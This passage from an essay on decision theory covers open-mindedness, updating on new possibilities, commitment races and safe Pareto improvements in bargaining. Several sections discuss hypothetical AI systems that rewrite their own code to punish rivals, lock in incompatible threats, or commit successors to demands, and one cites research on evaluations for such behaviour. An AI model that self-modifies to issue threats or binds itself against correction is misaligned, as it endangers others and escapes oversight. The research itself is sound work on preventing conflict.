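If her policy is to swerve when he dares, both types dare and she gets −1 either way. She should therefore swerve if *p* is more than 1/10. Suppose she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, so that *p* is 1/2. Always daring is then worth −5, and swerving when he dares is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, while a closed-minded Alice keeps daring and they crash if the predictor really is crazy.

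The result is different if *p* is 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so even the open-minded Alice keeps daring. She is certain to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An agent who took the predictor's move into account in the ordinary way would swerve, however small *p* had been. Open-mindedness saves Alice from a crash she can see coming only when daring was the wrong policy from the start, by the prior she now accepts.

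### Being made to think of something

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. He knows that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have had if she were known to be closed-minded.

| Alice's response when he dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
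| She swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

By swerving, Alice does 1 worse against the normal predictor but 9 better against the crazy one. When *p* is 1/2, swerving is better on average, so if she dares, she does badly by the prior she now accepts. But if she swerves, a normal predictor can exploit her. Macé and colleagues show that this conflict can arise whenever an adversary can make an agent aware of something, she then changes her policy in his favour, and the change is bad for her against him but good on average over everyone she might have met.

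Alice can sometimes avoid this difficulty by randomising. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and he can forecast her odds but not what she will do. He loses 1 if he swerves. If he dares, he loses 10 whenever she dares back, so he will swerve as long as she would dare back more than a tenth of the time. If she dares just over a tenth of the time, normal predictors swerve, and against a crazy one she averages about 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. When *p* is 1/2, her overall average is about −0.95, slightly better than always swerving, and no normal predictor exploits her. Once *p* is above about 0.53, though, always swerving is best and the conflict returns.

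Since an agent can't always have both, Macé and colleagues define two kinds of open-mindedness. An *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the policy that was best by her revised prior, even if this lets others exploit her. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless it would let others exploit her, in which case she returns to a policy she found acceptable before she thought of the new possibility. In the game with *p* at 1/2, Alice swerves if she is ex-ante optimal and dares if she is unexploitable.

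Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. The unexploitable Alice follows a policy that she now values at −5 when she could have had −1. She will actually face this choice, because she thinks of crazy predictors as a result of meeting one. That seems a lot to give up to stop a normal predictor from gaining at her expense.

One reader of the essay thought that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value, because a driver in Chicken who can change her mind is less convincing. This is true against a normal predictor, and the loss is the 1 in the table. But Alice may face someone who doesn't care how convincing she is, so it doesn't follow that she should never change her mind.

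Another critic argued that open-minded agents are no less vulnerable to threats than ordinary ones. If agents add every new strategy they hear of to their priors, others can deliberately adopt alarming strategies and wait for the agents to give in. The reply was that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would also have swerved, and normal predictors would still have taken advantage of her. So she is no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along.

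This is a good answer if the number of crazy predictors doesn't depend on what Alice does. But suppose 5% of predictors would dare whatever she did, and another 45% would commit to always daring, but only if they knew she would give in. If she swerves, half the predictors she meets will be committed to daring. If she is known to keep daring, only 5% will be, and she will get −0.5 on average instead of −1. When deciding whether to swerve, she should count only the predictors who would be crazy even if she never gave in.

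Open-mindedness also depends on a sensible estimate of *p*. Suppose only one predictor in a hundred is crazy, but Alice gives every newly imagined type a probability of 1/2. She swerves and gets −1, although always daring would have given her −0.1 on average. An agent who overestimates the probability of every alarming possibility is easy to exploit, even if she had a good reason to reconsider.

### Reasons to stop being open-minded

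An open-minded agent may at some point want to commit to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues think this requires at least one of three conditions.

First, open-mindedness takes more computation. Alice has to construct a new prior and compare her policies again each time something occurs to her, whereas a closed-minded agent only has to follow the plan. In the game with *p* at 1/2, choosing again improves her average from −5 to −1, so it's worth doing if she values the effort at less than 4. But she doesn't know whether it's worth doing until she has done some of the work, and most new ideas won't affect her choice. It helps that she only has to decide whether *p* is above or below 1/10, and a rough estimate is often enough for that.

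An agent may also want to become closed-minded because she expects that staying open-minded will give her beliefs or preferences she doesn't endorse now. For instance, Alice might know she is about to spend a week with a skilled persuader who will suggest one frightening possibility after another. She may trust her present judgement more than her judgement at the end of the week, much as Ulysses does on his way past the bar.

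The remaining condition is that others treat her differently for being open-minded, all else being equal. A predictor only needs to know Alice's plan to forecast what she will do if she is closed-minded. If she is open-minded, he also has to work out which ideas will occur to her and what prior she will build from them. A predictor with limited computing power might manage the first forecast but not the second, and so respond only to the closed-minded Alice's threat to dare.

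These conditions are more likely to hold for a bounded agent than for an ideal one, so a bounded agent may have good reason to close its mind about some things. Macé and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment for later because it would require a model of what an agent believes about its own future awareness.

### Which prior should she have had?

An open-minded agent needs a way to decide what her prior should have been. Macé and colleagues assume a theory of this without supplying one. They call it unrealistic to divide probability equally between the types, and suggest that Alice might instead think about how evolution could have shaped the predictors she meets.

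Equal division is unreliable in any case, because the result depends on how Alice counts the possibilities. If she counts ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, and gives all eleven equal probability, *p* is 1/11 and she dares. If she groups the normal ones together, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for carrying old beliefs over into a new prior. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already knew about, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after her awareness grows, then

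P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose you decide to give a probability of 1/5 to Jan being a leftist. Under the rule, you shrink the other three probabilities by the same proportion, so liberal falls from 25% to 20%, centrist from about 17% to 13%, and conservative from about 58% to 47%. In later work, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Lancaster's complaint that a theory of consumers is "remarkably empty" if nothing about their preferences among new goods can be inferred from their preferences among old ones. Their rule at least uses the agent's earlier beliefs. In a more general version, by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also rule out situations that the agent used to think possible.

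The rule doesn't specify how much probability to give the new possibility, which is what Alice needs to know. She had only one old hypothesis, that the predictor is normal, so she doesn't even have a ratio to preserve. She can set *p* to 0.01 or 0.9 without breaking the rule.

In other cases, it seems wrong to preserve the ratio. In an example from Anna Mahtani, which Pettigrew discusses, you are staying with your friend Bob and hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord. Then you realise there might be another tenant. Before this, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" were each as likely as "the singer is the landlord". If you keep both ratios, "the singer is Bob" must remain as likely as "the singer is a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

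Steele and Stefánsson offer another kind of counterexample. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This new possibility should change the ratio between the probabilities of the two old explanations, because it makes an affair less likely compared with friendship.

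A defender of the rule could say that your awareness first grows, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and that you then learn something, which changes it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since you have received no evidence beyond the suggestion itself. They seem to be right, at least if the rule is meant to tell you what to believe after somebody makes the suggestion.

A weaker rule would preserve the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general requirement too, using another of Mahtani's examples. You think a fair coin has a lion on its tails side, so heads and lion each have a probability of 0.5. Then you realise that a few coins of this type have Stonehenge there instead. Suppose you now think one coin in ten does. The probability of a lion falls to 0.45, while heads stays at 0.5.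 If you assume that you will see either heads or a lion, the probability of a lion is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, but under the weaker rule it should still be 0.5.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for keeping beliefs stable as an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two existing possibilities should usually stay the same when the new one is irrelevant to the comparison. For example, if you think your next neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet, realising that your landlord might sell the flat shouldn't change that ratio. A bounded agent can therefore leave most of her beliefs as they are, but she still has to recognise which ones the new possibility affects.

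### How much rationality requires

Pettigrew takes six standard arguments for updating on evidence and extends them to growing awareness. All six support the usual formula in the case of evidence, but the extended arguments lead to three different norms, so they don't settle how to respond to new possibilities.

Some of the arguments require you to choose the plan for changing your beliefs that has the highest expected value by your present probabilities. But those probabilities don't cover the ways your awareness might grow, so you can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to that growth. These arguments therefore place no constraint on how you respond, a result Pettigrew calls *Anything Goes*.

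Other arguments show that your present probabilities should be a weighted average of the ones you might later have. This *Weak Reflection Principle* excludes very little. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You could plan to lower your probability for the left to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change makes much sense, but the two probabilities average to 1/2, so the principle allows the plan. If your awareness could grow in more than one way, any change you actually make could be part of a plan the principle allows.

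The remaining arguments support *Conservatism*, the principle that you should keep your old probabilities, at least when the new possibilities only subdivide the old ones. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. Suppose you knew nothing about Jan, so you gave a third each to her being liberal, centrist and conservative, and then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises the total for liberal from a third to a half, because you would have divided your probabilities this way at the outset if you had known about all four. An open-minded agent likewise asks what her prior would have been if she had known about the new possibilities at the outset.

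On Pettigrew's view, the arguments for Conservatism apply only as long as your old probabilities keep their authority for you, and no rule of rationality requires that they do. They tend to lose it when you realise that you would have started with different probabilities if you had been aware of more possibilities. The loss usually affects only related beliefs. Thinking of the possibility that Jan is a leftist may unsettle your other beliefs about her politics, but won't unsettle your beliefs about what you had for breakfast.

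Some constraints remain. If you realised that Jan might be a leftist but still gave liberal, centrist and conservative a probability of a third each, you would be willing to bet £1 on each of the three, with a correct bet paying £3. You would get your £3 back if Jan held any of those positions and lose it if she was a leftist, so you could lose money but never gain any. Alice is open to the same kind of loss if she remains certain that the predictor is normal. This gives her a reason to make *p* greater than 0, but doesn't help her decide whether it should be above or below 1/10.

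Pettigrew's conclusion makes open-mindedness less useful as a guide to action. Two Alices who started with the same beliefs and thought of the same possibility could reasonably settle on probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2, so that one would dare and the other would swerve. (Someone who thinks the evidence always determines a single rational set of probabilities would disagree, but she would still have to say what those probabilities are.) A predictor who wants to exploit Alice also has to know which probability she would settle on.

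### Can an agent reconstruct her prior?

A commenter on the essay doubted that the question of what prior an agent should have had is well defined. To answer it, the agent has to remove the effects of everything she has observed and keep the effects of everything she has thought of or worked out. Like Soto, the commenter wasn't sure that knowledge divides cleanly in this way. Even if it did, people could still influence each other's thinking, so an agent who ignored only her observations might face the same pressure to commit early.

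Alice's case shows why the division is difficult. She thought of the crazy type because she saw the predictor dare. She is supposed to keep the idea and ignore the observation, but the observation may make the idea seem more plausible to her. If she had read about crazy predictors in a book, she might have given them a probability of 0.02. Now that one seems to be driving straight at her, she may find it hard to believe that her probability should ever have been that low.

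Mathematical facts raise a further difficulty. Suppose Omega bases its game on a mathematical claim that the agent has never considered, and she understands the claim and proves it at the same moment. An open-minded agent should ask what probability she should have assigned to the claim before she had the proof. Nobody has a settled method for assigning it. The reply to the commenter was that every theory that relies on priors about mathematics has the same problem. That is true, but the agent still needs the number to decide whether to pay.

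Deferring to an earlier self, as in UDT1.01, doesn't help when the possibility is completely new. The agent has to construct a view from general principles, and she may later think those principles were wrong too. Macé and colleagues would like open-mindedness to extend to such principles, so that an agent who finds a better way of setting priors can revise her commitments again. But they aren't certain that any correct principles exist.

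## When waiting lets someone else commit first

An agent who can revise her commitments or fill them in later may still have a reason to hurry. While she is thinking, someone else may commit first and leave her to choose between giving in and fighting. In a *commitment race*, each party gains by committing before the other, so each is under pressure to commit before it has thought enough. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains how such races start and why they can end badly for everyone.

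### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents who choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. When someone credibly threatens such an agent, it compares giving in with resisting and doesn't care that the threat was malicious. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

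When two agents meet, the first to commit sets the terms. If they are dividing a pie, one can commit to taking 90%, leaving the other to choose between 10% and a fight. Concern for reputation usually prevents this. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over his lunch money if doing so will attract more bullies. But reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes.

Which agent commits first depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If a driver in a game of Chicken works out that her opponent will never swerve, she is in the same position as if she had watched him throw away his steering wheel. She can therefore end up second just by thinking about him. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents who see its advantages have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible.

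The obvious danger is that both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet and are locked into a war.

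Two reasonable standards can clash. Suppose two farmers must share 100 acres, and neither gets any land if they fail to agree. The first can use all of it, the second can't use more than 50 acres, and each values every usable acre equally. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most he could get, which is about 67 acres for the first and 33 for the second. If each farmer has vowed to fight for the standard that favours him, their demands add up to about 117 acres.

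Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents can fail to foresee this, because the race gives them an incentive to commit before they have thought enough. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits individually from committing a little earlier. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

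Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might be more prone to them, because software can bind itself by changing its code, other systems may find such commitments easier to believe, and retaliation and reputation may restrain some systems less than they restrain us. He isn't certain the problem is big. He has since pointed out that the incentive reverses if most of the agents one will meet have strong defences against exploitation, because threatening them only starts fights.

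### How long can she afford to think?

Some invented numbers show when an agent should take the risk of waiting. Suppose a commitment she makes now is worth 4 to her, and one she makes after more thought is worth 8.5. If her rival commits while she is thinking, she has to adapt to his commitment and gets −1. If the probability of this is *h*, she should wait only if

8.5(1 − *h*) − *h* > 4

which means that *h* must be below about 0.47.

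The threshold depends on how much she would gain by thinking and how much she would lose by coming second. If thinking would improve her commitment from 4 to just 4.5, she should wait only if *h* is below about 0.09. If instead coming second were worth 3 rather than −1, she could wait as long as *h* was below about 0.82. Option value also gave her a reason to keep learning before she signed the contract, but in that case nobody could take the option away from her.

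Now suppose her rival has the same payoffs, and that if both think first, they find compatible commitments worth 8.5 to each. If each is confident that the other will think, both wait and get 8.5. If each puts *h* at 0.5, both commit immediately. Each hurries only because the other might, so this can happen even when neither is aggressive.

Committing now is worth 4 only if her rival sees her commitment and gives way. Suppose there is a probability *k* that he is committing at the same moment, and that a clash is worth −10. Committing now is then worth 4(1 − *k*) − 10*k*. If *h* is 0.6, waiting is worth 2.8, so committing now is worse if *k* is above about 0.086. In this example, it makes sense to hurry only if her rival is fast enough to commit first when she stops to think, but unlikely to commit at the same moment as her if she doesn't.

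### Thinking first and acting on an earlier view

Retroactive commitment seems to make the rush to commit first unnecessary. An agent could think as long as she liked, find out what her rival had done, and then act as she would have committed to act before she knew. If daring was the best policy before she knew, she would dare even after watching him throw away his steering wheel. A rival who foresaw this would gain nothing by committing first. A son-of-CDT agent, by contrast, gives in to a rival who got his information early enough.

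In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts part of this argument. If an agent can decide this way, and others believe it, she can avoid careless commitments. For example, a farmer who insisted on 67 acres only because he had never heard of Nash's solution could take it into account later. DiGiovanni thinks these are big assumptions, because using what one learns works well in almost every other decision, so others may doubt that the agent will ignore what she learns in this one.

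DiGiovanni's main objection is that to keep her bargaining power, each agent has to ignore the other's demand. If both do so, they are like two drivers who choose at the same moment without seeing each other. Suppose Carol and Dan play Chicken with these payoffs:

| Your choice | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | 1 | −10 |

Let *s* be the probability that the other driver swerves. Daring is worth *s* − 10(1 − *s*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *s*), so daring is better only if *s* is above 0.9.

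Suppose Carol's prior gave Dan a 95% chance of swerving. Daring then had an expected value of 0.45 and swerving −0.05, so she would have committed to daring. If Dan's prior gave her the same chance of swerving, he would have too. Even if they now spend years studying each other and predict the crash, both still act on the old estimate and get −10. Neither driver adjusts to the other, unlike the normal predictor in the earlier example, who adjusted his move to Alice's policy.

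Accurate priors reduce the danger but don't remove it. If each player dares 10% of the time and both know it, neither can do better by changing. They still crash once in every hundred games on average, and each averages −0.1, whereas each would get 0 if both always swerved.

Carol and Dan might escape by recognising that they think alike. If they were exact copies and knew it, both would swerve, because daring would guarantee a crash. A much weaker link is also enough. Let *a* be the probability that Dan dares if Carol does, and *b* the probability that he dares if she doesn't. Her expected payoff is 1 − 11*a* if she dares and −*b* if she swerves. If *b* is 0.05, she should swerve once *a* is above about 0.095, which means Dan needs to be only about five percentage points more likely to dare if she does.

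This makes their position less hopeless than DiGiovanni's comparison suggests, at least when a crash is much worse than giving way. But DiGiovanni's earlier doubt that a shared decision theory is enough to link two people's choices applies here too, especially if they have learned from different opponents. An agent who expects others to concede also has a reason to make her decision independent of theirs.

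### Would well-designed agents race?

Soto's post described a trade-off between learning and bargaining power, which Yudkowsky rejected in a comment. He thought a rational agent should never fear information, since an updateless agent can respond to it as her past self would have wanted. The only exception would be if someone punished her for learning, and he thought the punisher would lose by it.

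Soto agreed, and said he had described updateless agents as scared of information partly to keep the explanation simple. The difficulty is deciding whether an action should *depend* on the information. Carol faces the same problem as Alice. If she swerves whenever Dan dares, Dan can exploit her, and if she doesn't, she may crash. Which policy is better depends on her prior. Soto knew of no convincing argument that very capable agents would all have priors that led them to compatible policies.

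Another commenter suggested that agents should first try to agree on a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If that failed because Dan had already committed to daring, Carol should dare back often enough to make him regret it, much as Alice could by randomising. Here, daring back more than one time in eleven would leave Dan worse off than the coin toss.

Soto asked why Carol would do this once Dan really had committed, since swerving would then be better for her. It makes sense only if Dan might have foreseen it and responded. Dan could also commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his own. And to look for a fair plan, each has to think about the other, which agents in a race are afraid to do. Soto still considered this kind of agreement one of the more plausible ways for agents to avoid conflict, provided they feel safe enough to look for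 it.

Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent needn't stay ignorant, which removes one reason to commit quickly. But it doesn't settle which of Carol and Dan should swerve. Kokotajlo has suggested a compromise in which agents keep thinking but don't consider what hostile rivals might do until they have found good ways to bargain. This would preserve time for useful thought, as long as the agents could tell in advance which thoughts to postpone.

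### Insisting on a fair share

A common proposal is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and you think $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so they get slightly less than $5 on average. Anyone who takes your policy into account will see that they can't gain by asking for more than $5.

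DiGiovanni asks why the other player should take your policy into account, given that you chose it without regard to his. The other player may have committed to demanding $9 because he thinks most people will accept $1. You then accept a little less than 5/9 of the time, and otherwise neither of you gets anything, so you average about $0.56 when you could have had $1. The policy works well if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees about what is fair, or if the other players adjust to it.

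Yudkowsky proposed a gentler procedure for people whose ideas of fairness differ. Each begins with the outcome they consider fair, then makes offers that get steadily worse for both, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two series of offers should meet at a bargain that wastes a little but is much better than a fight. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

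But one side may refuse to adopt the procedure. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down from a real fight. If both adopt the procedure, Friendly will know that disagreement is less dangerous and may demand more. Clippy therefore prefers that disagreement stay dangerous. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard.

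### Commitments that depend on the other party's program

If agents can read each other's programs, they can make *conditional commitments*, which depend on what the other has committed to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it will cooperate, and neither has to commit first. Later versions are less fragile because they check whether the other player will cooperate instead of requiring identical programs.

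Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Reading each other's programs helps less when players want different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. If they meet in slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1, and these payoffs are reversed in slot 2. Each gets 1 if they meet in slot 3, and nothing if the assistants choose different slots.

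Each person can submit a stubborn program that always chooses her favourite slot, or a flexible one that chooses it unless the other program is stubborn. Let *q* be the probability that the other program is flexible. The stubborn program earns 3 against a flexible one and nothing against a stubborn one, so its expected payoff is 3*q*. The flexible program earns 1 against a stubborn one and nothing against another flexible one, so its expected payoff is 1 − *q*. If each person thinks *q* is above 1/4, both submit the stubborn program and they never meet.

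The agents must also be able to read each other's programs in time. Suppose two AI systems can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Both may make that commitment before either sees the other's.

### A minute to change one's mind

The *boomerang protocol* deals with this delay by making commitments provisional. The parties register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, say one minute. Before the minute is up, its maker seals a decision to keep or withdraw it, and nobody opens the decision until the period has ended. The decision may depend on another party's only if that party's period ends first.

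Suppose a crash is worth −100, daring against a swerver 10, and swerving −20. Carol commits to daring one second after the start, and Dan does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Here Dan can seal the decision "if Carol keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". He gets −20 if she keeps it and 10 if she withdraws. If he decided to dare unconditionally, he would get −100 or 10, respectively. Carol can't see his sealed decision, so he can't use it to frighten her into withdrawing.

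Carol might still withdraw if Dan could show her what he had sealed. The protocol discourages him from showing her by letting anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets Carol make her withdrawal conditional on Dan carrying out a proposal, which leaves room for a bargain that is better for both of them. For example, Dan might propose that they both stop their cars, that he publicly admit Carol is the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. He would then get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10.

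The protocol gives both parties time to think, but it still rewards whoever commits first, so they race at the start. It also works only if people can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere, which is the hardest part according to the proposal. Someone who comes second might still dare, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A trusted intermediary could also help people get around the secrecy rule by sealing the decisions they had announced in public.

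### Making conflict less costly without changing who wins

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties settle a dispute that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have behaved without it. The idea grew out of unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the formal theory in 2022.

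DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two countries that would otherwise fight over some territory. The countries instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as it would have had of winning the war. Suppose the land is worth 100, the first country would win with probability 0.6, and a war would do 30 worth of damage to each side. War is then worth 30 to the first country and 10 to the second, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. But the countries have to agree on the chances, and each may exaggerate its strength.

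In Chicken, Carol and Dan can't simply agree to make the crash less harmful. If they each got −1 instead of −10 when both dared, daring would never be worse than swerving, so both would have a reason to dare. Clippy refused Yudkowsky's procedure because of this problem.

The remedy is to change all the payoffs together, so that each player keeps the same reasons for choosing one action over another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies *token games*, in which players first commit to what they will really do after each possible pair of announced moves. They then play the game by announcing moves, which have no effect in themselves. Others can check afterwards whether the players kept their word.

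In Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the players can also pay each other. One example is a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede by choice, because swerving is always better for her. With a payment, though, conceding becomes useful. If the first player announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. The full set of payoffs is:

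| What the players announce | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Switching to the token game changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. In both games, a player should dare only if the other will swerve with probability above 5/6, so the switch gives neither player a new reason to be aggressive. If they will play both games the same way, neither loses by switching, whatever they expect to happen. They therefore don't have to agree about who would have given way, which is what they would be most likely to argue about.

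There must also be something left to gain. Without the option of conceding, every outcome except the crash already gives the players the maximum total of 6, so payments can't improve those outcomes. Improving only the crash would change the players' incentives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by bringing in an outside bettor. The players agree that if both announce "dare", they will avoid the real crash, play an outcome whose payoffs total 6, and pay the bettor 24. This leaves them with −9 each, as before. Someone who thinks each will announce "dare" with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for the right to collect the 24. The players share that money whatever happens. They mustn't learn the price until they have played, because it could reveal how the bettor expects them to behave. The bettor also mustn't be able to influence them.

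In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. The players can divide the gains in many ways, so the original bargaining problem partly returns.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for agents that can read each other's programs. Each program makes its usual demand but also lists outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If any outcome is on both lists, the programs choose one of these; otherwise the clash stands. An agreement is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A player can safely list any outcome that gives the other player no more than her worst efficient agreement would, because listing it gives her no new reason to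 hold out for more.

Under their assumptions, the players can therefore be sure of getting at least that minimum. In the scheduling example it is 1 each, from meeting in slot 3. For Carol and Dan it is −1 each, which is much better than −10. The method can't guarantee them more, and it requires each to be certain that the other won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. The proof also takes as given what each expects the other's program to do, so it doesn't rule out that both will make bolder demands once they know a clash will be less harmful.

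Agents also have to adopt these methods before they make commitments that rule them out. An agent that has committed to rejecting any arrangement it didn't propose can't benefit from a safe improvement somebody else discovers later. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in incompatible commitments first or weaken others' incentives to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make safe improvements more likely. Outside researchers there stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for clearly harmful behaviour. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a way to begin such tests.
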